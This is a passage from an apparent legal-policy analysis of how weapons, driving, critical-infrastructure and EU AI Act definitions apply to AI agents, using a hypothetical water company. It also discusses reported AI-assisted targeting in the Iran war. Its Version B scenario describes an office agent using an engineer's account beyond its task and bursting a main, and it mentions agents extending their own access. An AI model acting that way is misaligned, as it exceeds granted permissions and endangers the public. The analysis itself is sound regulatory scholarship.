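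States now share a description of autonomous weapons but have not agreed on a law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the September text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, even though it did not reflect all the progress the talks had made. Turkey, in the transcript, accepted the same text only on the understanding that it is descriptive and creates no new obligations, and opposed using it as a step towards a binding treaty. The American directive and the Geneva drafts share the core idea of a weapon that picks and attacks its target with no person intervening, whereas there is less agreement on the meaning of "AI agent".

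### Software that proposes targets to a person

Both definitions exclude systems whose targets are selected by a person. Software that searches satellite images and gives an officer a ranked list of possible targets does not attack anything, and the missile that follows goes where the officer sent it. Sari treats such decision-support tools as a separate class for this reason. Even if the software counted as part of the weapon system, the officer's approval would make that system semi-autonomous at most.

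The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 made this boundary matter. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that the American military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That average of at least one target every 86 seconds would be hard to reach if people assembled every target file by hand. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many officers can work at once and some of the planning may have come earlier.

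One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek describes press reports, based on American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir rejects the blame and says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

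The two sides may both be right. Software can work as its maker intended and still pass on an old record, and an officer can approve a target without checking how old the record is. Neither would make the system an autonomous weapon, because by every account a person approved the strike.

The argument for leaving the line where it is relies on the duties of the person who selects the target. Under the law of armed conflict, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, whether or not they use software. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target and confirming that it is the one they mean to hit. A person who selects the target can complete all of these steps before launch, so a law on autonomous weapons would have little to add.

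That defence assumes that the approval is a real check. If the same software gathers the information, scores its reliability and suggests the conclusion, an officer who reads only its summary has no independent way to find the mistake. Critics might cite the Geneva chair's phrase about targets that personnel have "themselves determined", because approving a machine's list is arguably less than determining the targets. But the phrase is part of a description of weapons, and an ordinary missile fired at an approved location does not select its target.

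Just Security says it is unclear where AI systems that propose courses of action to commanders would fall in the Pentagon's categories, and calls for the revised directive to address them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Directive 3000.09 does not cover the use of AI as such or how to test it. Public debate has been similarly narrow. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed in February over whether Claude could be used in fully autonomous weapons, but settling that question would not cover a model that only drafts the target list.

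The water company could set up its agent in the same way, so that it suggests hundreds of pump changes a day and an engineer clicks "approve" on each one. By the logic of the weapons definitions, the agent would not be autonomous, even if the engineer had stopped reading the suggestions.

### What would replace the task and the domain at the water company

The driving definition works because the task is the same in design and on the road. Waymo's cars do the same job as human drivers, so the company can compare their safety records. Fortune reported that its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. That average did not reveal the trouble at freeway closures, so it is still useful to divide permits by domain. The weapons definition is weaker because experts still argue over what "select" includes, but a military can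 at least test a weapon on a range with real targets and decoys and record which ones it attacks.

A general-purpose agent comes with no such job. The table sets a robotaxi beside Versions A and B of the example.

| | Robotaxi | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Driving | Running the pump schedules | Clearing a backlog of repair tickets |
| Domain | The roads and conditions in its permit | Named pumps, a pressure range and normal demand, if managers write them down | Whatever the engineer's account can reach |
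| Response to a failure | Stops somewhere safe | Returns to a fixed schedule or calls an engineer, if managers arrange it | Nobody planned one |
| Who could test it on the task beforehand | The maker | The water company | Nobody, because nobody expected it to touch the pumps |

In Version A, the managers give the agent a task as definite as driving. They could also define its domain as these 30 pumps, pressures between two limits, ordinary demand and all sensors working. An engineer would take over outside that domain, such as during a burst main or a large fire. The managers would have to design this fallback more carefully than a car maker does, because a car can usually stop and be fairly safe, while pumps that stop can leave a district without water. They could then test the agent on a computer model of the pipe network before connecting it to the real one.

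After the sale, all of that work falls to the water company. The provider sold the agent for office work and could not have tested it on pumps it did not know about. A British-style authorisation could still apply, because the self-driving test covers vehicles that are "adapted" as well as those designed to drive themselves, and the managers adapted the agent for this purpose. But the water company would then be named as responsible, though it may know very little about how the agent's model behaves.

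In Version B, no test could define the agent's task in advance. A backlog of tickets might contain a broken chair, a faulty printer and a complaint about low pressure, and each would require the agent to use a different system. In J3016's terms, the agent also made the strategic decision, because it worked out where to go as well as how to get there. J3016 requires sustained performance, which excludes emergency braking. A definition copied from it would also exclude the agent's single change to one pump, which took only a moment. The intention required by the British test is missing too, because nobody had adapted the agent to run pumps.

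The closest thing to a domain in Version B is the list of systems that the engineer's account can open, which nobody drew up with the agent in mind. The control system enforces this list whatever the agent concludes, which is one advantage the list shares with a freeway boundary. An administrator can also read the list and could have removed the pumps from it, as the DMV removed the freeways.

For Version B, a test of capability like the one in Geneva would work better than a test of intention, if it applied to the agent together with its accounts. Once the administrator connected the engineer's account, the agent could change pump settings, whatever anyone had bought it for. The same test would give no useful answer if it applied to the product as sold, before any customer has given it accounts.

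## Critical infrastructure: defined by importance, by sector and by named operator

Laws on critical infrastructure define the facilities that a machine's bad choice could damage, such as water works, power grids and hospitals, and mostly don't address how the machine makes its choices. Some base the definition on how much harm a failure would do, some list sectors such as energy and water, and some have a government name individual operators.

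### The American test of importance

The best-known definition comes from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or national public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that this definition is still law and that other statutes often incorporate it.

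The test depends only on consequences, so no new kind of tool can fall outside it. It applies equally whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI agent stops the pumps. But it is hard to apply. A week without water would be a calamity for the example company's city, but whether it would be debilitating for the United States is a matter of judgment, because the statute sets no numerical threshold.

The statute gives no figures for deciding which assets are critical, and nominations varied widely when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked the states for them. Its national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the additions included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City listed subway stations separately. In 2007 Congress ordered a shorter, classified list as well. DHS later set thresholds for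 that list based on deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and harm to national security, and by May 2021 it held 1,404 assets. The two lists had different purposes, so their sizes are not strictly comparable. But the shorter list became manageable only after officials added the thresholds, and some of its intended users told government auditors that it was of little use.

An issue brief from Auburn University (2025) argues that thirty years of widening the definition have made "critical infrastructure" nearly useless as a term for setting priorities. This breadth matters less than it might, because meeting the definition does not by itself oblige an operator to do anything. US federal policy has relied mostly on voluntary partnerships with the companies that own the infrastructure. In March 2025 DHS ended the arrangements that had let the government and these companies talk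 confidentially, and an executive order that month moved more responsibility to state and local governments. A year later, the Congressional Research Service found that the policy documents meant to carry out that order were still unavailable.

### Lists of sectors

A list of sectors is much easier to apply. The United States lists 16. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2024 presidential memorandum kept them all and added none, although in 2022 DHS had raised the possibility of adding space and the bioeconomy. There were still 16 in March 2026. The list gives each sector a responsible federal agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water, according to the part reproduced by SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site.

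The European Union lists 11 sectors in Directive (EU) 2022/2557, its law on the resilience of critical entities: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Each entry is narrower than its title. Drinking water covers suppliers and distributors, but not a distributor for which water is a minor part of a business in other goods. (Montana's law on AI in infrastructure uses a list of facilities instead.)

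A list of sectors covers both a village well and a city's main pumping station, so lawmakers usually add a second condition before they impose duties. For example, America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires only community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, and to prepare emergency plans.

### Operators that a government names

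Under the European directive, the second condition is that a member state has identified the individual operator as a critical entity. Until the state does so, a water company is not a critical entity, however many people it supplies.

The state first assesses the risks to essential services, those crucial to society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. It then applies three criteria to each organisation: it must provide at least one essential service, it must operate and have its critical infrastructure on that state's territory, and an incident at the organisation must be capable of significantly disrupting that service or others that depend on it. To judge whether disruption would be significant, officials consider the number of users, the other sectors that rely on the service, the severity and duration of the possible harm, market share, the area affected and whether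 customers have an alternative. Households, for example, usually have no alternative to their water company.

The directive sets no minimum size for critical entities and leaves any numerical thresholds to the member states. The European Commission (2025) issued non-binding guidelines to encourage the states to apply the criteria consistently. In Ireland, an organisation that officials propose to designate can make representations before they decide, according to the law firm Matheson's *Critical entity designation in Ireland*.

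Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, and must notify each one within a month of identifying it. A company notified on 17 July has until 17 April 2027 to assess its own risks, and its other resilience duties begin on 17 May 2027. Those duties include physical protection, recovery plans, control of access to sensitive systems, and a first report to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. Banks, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure are exempt because other EU laws cover them.

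EU countries have applied the directive unevenly. In April 2026 the Commission took seven of them, including France, Poland and Spain, to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to write it into national law, according to Water News Europe's *Seven EU countries taken to Court for failing to protect critical entities*. An EU directive generally binds companies only through national laws. DLA Piper's *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026) explains that Germany and the Czech Republic expect operators to assess for themselves whether they qualify. Denmark was due to notify several hundred companies on the day of the designation deadline, according to B.T.'s *Fredag skal samfundskritiske virksomheder udpeges efter EU-lov* (2026), but Teige's *Denmark Misses a Security Deadline* (2026) reports that it was still identifying operators almost four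 months later.

The Danish authorities also decided not to publish the names, because a public list would help attackers choose targets. As a result, a company that sells an AI agent to thousands of offices cannot look up which of its customers are critical entities, so a law requiring providers to take special care with these customers would have to require the customers to identify themselves.

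The directive defines critical infrastructure as any asset, equipment or system, or part of one, that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service", and the EU AI Act borrows this definition. The definition covers what a service depends on, which can leave out things that could harm the service. In Version A, where the agent runs the pump schedules, the agent could itself become critical infrastructure if the company can no longer run the pumps without it. In Version B, the agent does office work and the water would still flow if someone deleted it, so the agent falls outside the definition even though it can burst a main.

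### The size rule in NIS2

The *EU Directive on Cybersecurity*, adopted in 2022 and usually called NIS2, mostly applies without authorities having to designate each organisation. It binds organisations of the types listed in its two annexes, such as drinking water suppliers, if they are at least medium-sized. In practice that means 50 or more staff, or an annual turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. The directive covers a few types, such as the registries that run top-level internet domains, at any size.

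A company that a state names as a critical entity also falls under NIS2, whatever its size. It belongs to the stricter "essential" class, which authorities can inspect without waiting for signs of a breach. DLA Piper gives the example of a small water operator below the NIS2 threshold, which could still be covered this way. Finland's national law follows this approach, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

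The table applies the four definitions to the example company, on the assumption that it has 120 staff.

| Definition | What decides | Does the company count? | When do duties begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US test of 2001 | Whether its loss would be debilitating for the country | Doubtful | Only if another law uses the test |
| US sector list | Its line of business | Yes | The list alone imposes none |
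| EU critical entities directive | A decision by the member state | Once the state has named it | Mostly ten months after notice |
| NIS2 | Its line of business and its size | Yes | As soon as the national law applies |

NIS2 may change, since the Commission proposed amendments to simplify it in January 2026.

### Duties that apply whatever the tool

These laws are the best reply to the claim that general-purpose agents escape regulation. A water operator has to keep supplying water and keep its systems secure whether it uses an engineer, a float switch or an AI agent, so nobody needs to decide whether the agent is "autonomous" or what its seller intended it for.

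NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the systems an operator uses. These must cover risk analysis, access control, supplier security, backup and recovery, staff training and checks on whether the measures work. The company's directors must approve the measures and can be liable for breaches. For an essential entity, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

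In Version A, the managers would therefore have to analyse the risk before letting the agent run the pumps, limit what its account can change and keep a way to run the pumps without it. NIS2 does not mention testing AI agents, so a regulator would have to argue that connecting an untested one fell short of the appropriate measures the directive requires. That should not be difficult to argue when the agent controls a city's water supply.

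In Version B, the company was arguably in breach from the day the account was connected, months before the agent touched a pump. A company with a working access policy would have refused to give an office tool an engineer's rights, or would at least have noticed. If the burst main was a significant incident, the company would also have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

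The American electricity industry has more detailed rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes security standards for the high-voltage grid, and federal regulators can impose penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day. The standards do not cover water works, so suppose a power company uses the example agent, which can reach grid controls instead of pumps. The standards protect computer equipment whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. Like the 2001 test, this one depends on consequences, but it adds a time limit.

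An agent that runs the controls, as in Version A, would probably meet it. The company would then have to record the approved configuration of the system, authorise changes to it and, at the most important sites, test them first. If the agent's model runs in the provider's data centre, the provider's computers arguably become part of the protected system, and the power company would struggle to show that they comply, because it does not control them. In practice the standards could keep such an agent away from the most important grid controls.

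In Version B, the standards allow access only where the work needs it, so the engineer's account would again breach them. The company must check that account privileges are correct, but only once every 15 months, and the agent in the example found the pump in less time than that. The standards also require a background check on people with access to important systems, but the engineer whose account the agent borrowed would have passed. The EU's critical entities directive similarly provides for checks on the identity and criminal record of "persons" with remote access to control systems. An agent has no identity or criminal record to check, and a background check on the engineer does not show what the agent will do with the account.

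### What security agencies have told operators

General duties leave operators to work out what "appropriate" means for an AI system, but government agencies have begun to offer guidance. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps. The guidance comes close to ruling out large language models, the kind of model behind the example agent, for safety decisions in these systems.

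The risks CISA names include models of a physical process that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety procedures. At the water company, drift might mean the agent keeps pumping for last year's pattern of demand after a new housing estate has opened. WaterISAC, the American water industry's security network, passed the guidance on to utilities the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance* (2025).

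In July 2026 the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the application of Article 13(5) of Directive (EU) 2022/2557*, which deal with the measures critical entities should take. They call for manual overrides in operational technology and for rules on when a person must step in. Two paragraphs earlier, they recommend automation to prevent human error in error-prone tasks. The two recommendations are compatible, but after years of automation an operator may have nobody on shift who remembers how to run the equipment by hand, and the override would then be of little use.

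All of this advice suits Version A, in which managers know they are putting AI in charge of pumps. In Version B, nobody at the company thinks it has done that, and an administrator connecting an office tool has no reason to read a document on industrial control. The allied agencies' 2026 guidance on agents fits that administrator's mistake much better, because it warns about privileges that are too broad and seldom reviewed. Neither document is binding, but a regulator or a judge in a negligence case could consult both.

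### Where the operator's duties stop

The duties in these laws fall on the operator, not the agent's provider. NIS2 requires a water company to consider the security of its suppliers, and the company can try to set security requirements for them by contract, but a mid-sized utility has little bargaining power with a large AI company. The provider may have its own duties under NIS2 if it counts as a cloud service, but those concern the security of its service. It could meet them all and still sell an agent that treats finding a login as permission to use it.

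That division is defensible because the water company knows what the pumps can handle and chose which accounts to connect. It is harder to defend when the fault is in the agent itself. If the agent tends to extend its own access whenever a task stalls, every customer has the same problem but sees only its own part of it, and only the provider can correct the model.

Size thresholds leave a second gap. A water supplier with 12 staff and a small turnover is outside NIS2 unless its government names it, and most American community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. Those systems together supply only a small share of the population, so the thresholds make sense for ranking accidents that happen one at a time. But an agent that can break into one small water works can try hundreds in the same night, and a test that considers each operator's customers separately will rate each target as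 minor.

In Version C, where an outsider's agent breaks in from the internet, the company may be the only party with duties under these laws, although it never chose to use the agent. It must defend its systems and report the break-in to its national authorities, but neither directive requires it to tell the agent's provider, which may be the only organisation able to shut the agent down. Computer crime laws may apply to the outsider, at least if they meant to break in.

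## The EU AI Act's category for AI in critical infrastructure

The two EU directives on critical infrastructure impose duties on a water company but very few on the firm that built its AI agent, whereas the AI Act can impose duties on both. One of the Act's high-risk categories covers AI in critical infrastructure, and providers must test and document systems in that category before selling them. But the category covers only AI that serves as a "safety component", and the Commission has proposed interpreting that term so narrowly that it would exclude much of the software that runs pumps.

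### How a system enters the class

Article 6(2) makes an AI system high-risk if Annex III lists its use. Point 2 of the annex covers systems "intended to be used as safety components" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It omits hospitals, railways and food suppliers, which the critical entities directive covers. AI inside a train or a medical device can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), which deals with products that EU safety law already regulates.

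Under Article 3(14), a part is a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. At the water company, an AI system that stops a pump when the pressure climbs too high performs a safety function. An AI system that sets the pump's speed to save electricity does not, but it would still qualify if a wrong setting could burst a main and endanger people or property.

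Article 3(62) takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the critical entities directive. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare a task that a person then carries out. In its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for critical infrastructure, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than the minor supporting work the exemption covers.

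### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 3(14) of the AI Act in July 2026. The legislators thought the old wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new text, a component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or to property. The wording on dangerous failure is unchanged.

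Under the new Article 6(1a), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, automation and convenience are not safety components. Under the new Article 6(1b), a system is still a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety". Both paragraphs apply to the whole Act, so they cover infrastructure as well as products.

The exception mentions health and safety but not property, which Article 3(14) still protects. If a faulty optimiser could flood empty cellars but not hurt anyone, whether it is a safety component would depend on whether flooding a cellar is "safety-related" under Article 6(1a), and lawyers could argue either side.

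The amendment also postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delay to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

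Even after December 2027, a system that was already on the market is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when that type and model was first sold, so a maker that sells its first AI pressure monitor in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged design for years without meeting the rules. The provider of a general-purpose agent would probably lose the exemption sooner because it replaces the underlying model often, although the authorities would have to decide whether a new model is a significant change of design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Many European cities own their waterworks, so it will matter whether a city-owned company counts as a public authority under this rule.

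### What the provider and the deployer must do

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and build in event logs and a means of human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Before selling the system, the provider has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Providers of infrastructure AI do this assessment themselves, and among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require an outside assessor.

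After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents, which include a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Unlike the two directives, the Act makes the firm that can change a high-risk system's model responsible for testing it.

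### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its proposed interpretation of these rules for public comment, in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. Slaughter and May's blog post *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* found no formal timetable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the Commission's latest steps on the Act on 24 November and did not include final guidelines, so the May draft appears to be the current text. The draft quotes the definition of a safety component as it stood before the July amendment.

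Even the final version of the Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*).

For infrastructure, the draft treats an AI system as a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions. In each case, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The examples in the table apply these functions to the water company.

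| Safety function in the draft | Possible example at the water company |
|---|---|
| Detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm | Software that spots a dangerous rise in pressure |
| Detecting a need for maintenance, where neglect may directly cause harm | Software that finds worn valves |
| Preventing physical harm | A system that will not let a pump start if its readings look wrong |
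| Controlling or limiting possible harm | A system that lowers the pressure around a weak pipe |
| Mitigating the consequences of harm | A system that closes off a burst main |
| Controlling or supervising another safety system | Software that checks whether an automatic shut-off valve still works |

The Commission would leave out AI that only supports staff, provides information, organises work or optimises performance and cost. Following recital 55 in the Act's preamble, it would also leave out AI used solely for cybersecurity. A program that only watches the company's network for intruders would therefore not be a safety component, even if an intruder could reach the pumps. A program that also watched the water pressure could still qualify.

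Anyone classifying an AI system should also consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm. If the water company has mechanical valves that release excess pressure, its AI pressure controller is less likely to be high-risk than the same controller in a town without such valves. This makes sense for ordinary faults, because the valves open whatever the software does. The argument is weaker if the backup is a computer program that the AI system can switch off through its account.

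### Examples on each side of the line

The draft classifies adaptive traffic lights as high-risk. The AI monitors traffic and changes the lights, and the Commission reasons that it limits possible harm to road users. A platform that analyses traffic data to improve the flow is not high-risk, because it only provides insights and does not itself change how traffic is managed.

The other examples do not all follow that line. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk although it only measures, and so is a system that predicts when sewage will overflow and affect drinking water. The Commission places patrol robots in heating plants outside the class because they can only detect problems and cannot intervene. Yet detecting a dangerous situation is the first of the six functions, and the pressure sensor cannot intervene either.

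The most similar pair of high-risk and non-high-risk examples is in electricity. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdowns is high-risk. A system that detects them so that a human operator can check them is not, because it only adds to the operator's information. In practice, one product might fit both descriptions, and its maker could choose between them by how it describes the product in its sales material.

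The most surprising entry on the high-risk list is a real-time translation tool for control-room staff and drivers who do not share a language. The tool contributes to safety, but only indirectly, and elsewhere the draft treats an indirect contribution as a reason to leave a system out.

The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. Yet it classifies cameras, radar and drones that guard the perimeter of an electricity plant as high-risk, although intruders are third parties. The Commission's stated reason is that this equipment physically protects the site, though it could also argue that the equipment is not designed solely against third parties because it detects fires or fallen trees.

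### The problem of maintenance

The second function in the table covers AI that detects a need for maintenance, and the Commission's example is a system that finds worn parts. In the section on gas, however, a tool that predicts when a pipeline will need maintenance is not high-risk, even though neglecting a worn gas pipe is clearly dangerous.

The Commission excludes the pipeline tool because it does not directly control safety functions and because the existing safety systems keep working without it. The first reason can't be the general rule, since finding worn parts is a safety function whether or not the software controls anything. The second reason fits better with the passage on backups. On that reading, a maintenance tool is high-risk if the operator relies on it to find faults, but not if inspections and alarms would find them anyway. The draft treats predictive maintenance for roads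 similarly, as one precaution among several.

This reading makes the examples consistent, but it leaves the maintenance function with little to cover. Few gas or water companies would hand over all their inspections to one program and keep no alarms. A tool could also become high-risk gradually, without any change to its software, as the company cancels inspections that the tool has made seem unnecessary, and there would be no clear date when the duties began.

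Recital 55 describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. The Commission uses this idea to include a system that recognises overweight loads on weak bridges, which it compares to an emergency button because the bridge works without it. But it excludes the traffic analytics platform and the road maintenance tool partly because the roads can function without them too. The same fact cannot decide both cases, so the outcome depends on the word "directly", which the draft does not define very precisely.

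### Optimisers that can do damage

The draft and the Act differ most on systems that are meant to save money or energy but can cause harm when they fail. For products, the European Commission includes them. Its examples are an AI system that improves the efficiency of a household gas boiler, if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, and one that times the closing of lift doors. Neither has safety as its purpose. The Commission considers how much the system influences the hazard, based on the system's design and likely faults.

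For infrastructure, the draft recognises only the six safety functions and excludes AI used for optimisation. An AI system in a kitchen boiler could therefore be a safety component because a fault might poison a family, while one that sets the pressure in a city's water mains for efficiency would not be.

The Commission has some support for treating the two differently. Article 3(14) refers to a component "of a product or of an AI system", and a waterworks is neither. Recital 55 describes infrastructure components by their protective role. But a recital can help interpret an article, not override it, and Article 3(14) applies to the whole Act. The July amendment weakened the Commission's case further, because Article 6(1b) now provides, for the whole Act, that a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component. A final version that kept the May wording would be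 hard to reconcile with Article 6(1b).

The draft is also inconsistent on this point. The Commission explains that an AI traffic control system is high-risk because a malfunction would cause gridlock, blocked ambulances and accidents at junctions. It accepts that a malfunction in software that forecasts power grid imbalances every 15 minutes could affect the grid's stability, but classifies that software as not high-risk because the link to harm is indirect.

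### Only designated operators count

The Commission also proposes that an AI system used in critical infrastructure should count as high-risk only if a member state has designated its operator a critical entity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes that the same system would not be high-risk at an operator without that status, and calls the result a "narrow gateway".

The Act does not state this condition explicitly. The definition it borrows from the directive refers to what an essential service needs and does not mention designation. The directive also requires a state to check where an operator's critical infrastructure is located when deciding whether to designate the operator, which suggests that infrastructure can be critical before its operator is designated.

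However, the Commission's list of essential services includes drinking water supply without a minimum size, so if designation were irrelevant, the pressure sensor in a village waterworks with two employees could be high-risk. The Commission's reading relies on the member states' decisions about which operators matter most instead of asking every AI provider to make a similar judgment. The drawback is that a system's legal status depends on whether the customer has been designated, which the provider may not know.

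Under the Commission's solution, a customer can require a compliant system in its purchasing terms without saying why. Providers can also choose to meet the high-risk requirements for all customers, which works for a maker of pressure sensors that sells only to utilities. A company that sells a general-purpose agent to thousands of offices has no commercial reason to do this unless enough customers ask.

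### The example agent under the test

Whether a general-purpose agent has an "intended purpose" in infrastructure is a separate question that depends on how the Act treats a product sold for every kind of work. The table's entry for Version A is based on the assumption that the managers' decision to put the agent in charge of the pumps determines its intended purpose.

| | Company designated as a critical entity | Company not designated |
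|---|---|---|
| Version A, agent told to protect the pumps and mains | High-risk | Not high-risk under the draft |
| Version A, agent told only to cut electricity costs | Probably not under the draft, probably yes under Article 6(1b) | Not high-risk under the draft |
| Version B, office agent with access to the pumps | Probably not | No |
| Version C, an outsider's agent | No | No |

If the managers tell the agent to watch the pressure and stop a pump before a main bursts, the agent performs a safety function and is high-risk if the company is designated. Independent relief valves might change that classification. Dividing the work between several agents probably would not, because the Commission's draft guidelines also classify linked agents as high-risk when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines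 high risk AI systems*.

If a water company's managers tell its AI agent only to keep the reservoirs full at the lowest electricity cost, the draft's exclusion of optimisers seems to apply. The company could still lose that argument because the agent controls the pumps, as adaptive traffic lights control traffic, rather than only supplying analysis. The case for including the agent is stronger under the Act itself, because a wrong setting can burst a main in a busy street and low pressure can draw dirty groundwater into the pipes. An authority would have to show that such a failure is more than a theoretical possibility. A record of the agent's mistakes on a computer model of the network would help.

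In Version B, the company buys the agent to summarise maintenance tickets. The draft lists managing trouble tickets for operators of digital infrastructure among the uses that are not high-risk, and the same reasoning should hold for water. Connecting the engineer's account lets the agent burst a main but gives it no safety function. Point 2 of Annex III requires that somebody intend the system to serve as a safety component in running the water supply, and nobody at the company or the provider did. The draft counts incorrect outputs and hazardous control decisions as failures, so someone could argue that raising the pressure to close a ticket was a malfunction and that the agent's failure now endangers people, but neither point would show the required intent.

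An outsider's agent, as in Version C, is outside the high-risk class because it is not a component of the waterworks. If the company buys an AI program to detect such intruders, that program is not high-risk either, because it serves only cybersecurity.

### Reasons for a narrow category, and against it

Utilities use a lot of software to forecast demand, schedule crews and compare prices, and most of it can at worst waste money. If the Act classed all of it as high-risk, a company might keep an old program that the Act does not regulate instead of adopting a better one that requires technical documentation. The European Commission says that, for products, the aim is a targeted high-risk class that spares low-risk systems unnecessary burdens, and the legislators gave a similar reason for rewriting the definition. Because most of the standards are unfinished, a wide class would also make many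 more firms comply without knowing exactly what is required. A designated water company already has duties under the directives for every tool it uses, including those the AI Act leaves out.

These are good reasons to exclude a demand forecast that an engineer reads. They are much weaker for an optimiser that changes pump settings by itself, because the operator's general duties do not make the provider test its model or disclose known faults. The narrow reading also gives sellers a reason to describe a product as a way to save energy. That description is a poor guide to the danger if the software can burst a main however it is described.

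The draft would regulate protective software more strictly than the software that controls the equipment. A water company could let an AI optimiser run its pumps without facing the high-risk rules, but would face them if it added an AI monitor to catch the optimiser's mistakes. That could discourage companies from buying the monitor. Staff who trust an alarm stop checking for themselves, so nobody notices when it fails. This is a reason to regulate the monitor strictly, but it also applies to a controller that has run the pumps without trouble for two years.

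Businesses do not see the draft guidelines as lenient overall. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) finds that the Commission reads the conformity assessment test for regulated products broadly, catching more systems than companies may have assumed, and that the Article 6(3) exemption may be narrower than many providers expect. A lift manufacturer could therefore find the draft demanding even if it hardly applies to a water company.

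## How the EU AI Act treats a system sold for every purpose

A pressure sensor for water mains has one obvious purpose, so its maker can check whether the AI Act lists that purpose as high-risk. A general-purpose agent may do paperwork in one workplace and run pumps in another. Its classification depends on whose description of its purpose counts, and on how the law treats a description that covers every use.

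### The provider's own words

Article 3(12) of the Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. The customer's intentions are not part of the definition. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 make the intended purpose the only test of whether a system falls under the uses listed in Annex III. A listed system stays on the list even if a person approves every output, and it can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The provider classifies its own system before the sale, and national authorities supervise.

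This test works well for a product with a particular use, because the documents exist before the sale, an inspector can read them, and the provider knows what to test. But suppose the example agent's brochure promises that it "connects to the software you already use and gets the job done". That description covers both summarising tickets and changing pump settings.

Nannini and colleagues call this a classification dilemma for companies that sell agent platforms to all kinds of customers. They suggest that a company either restrict the platform's intended purpose, both by contract and by technical means, or build the platform to meet the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger. Otherwise, a customer's high-risk use may later subject the company to duties it hasn't prepared for.

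The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside a system's intended purpose that the provider could expect. Only the provider of a high-risk system has to assess such misuse. An agent therefore does not become high-risk just because its provider can foresee that some office will carelessly connect it to industrial equipment.

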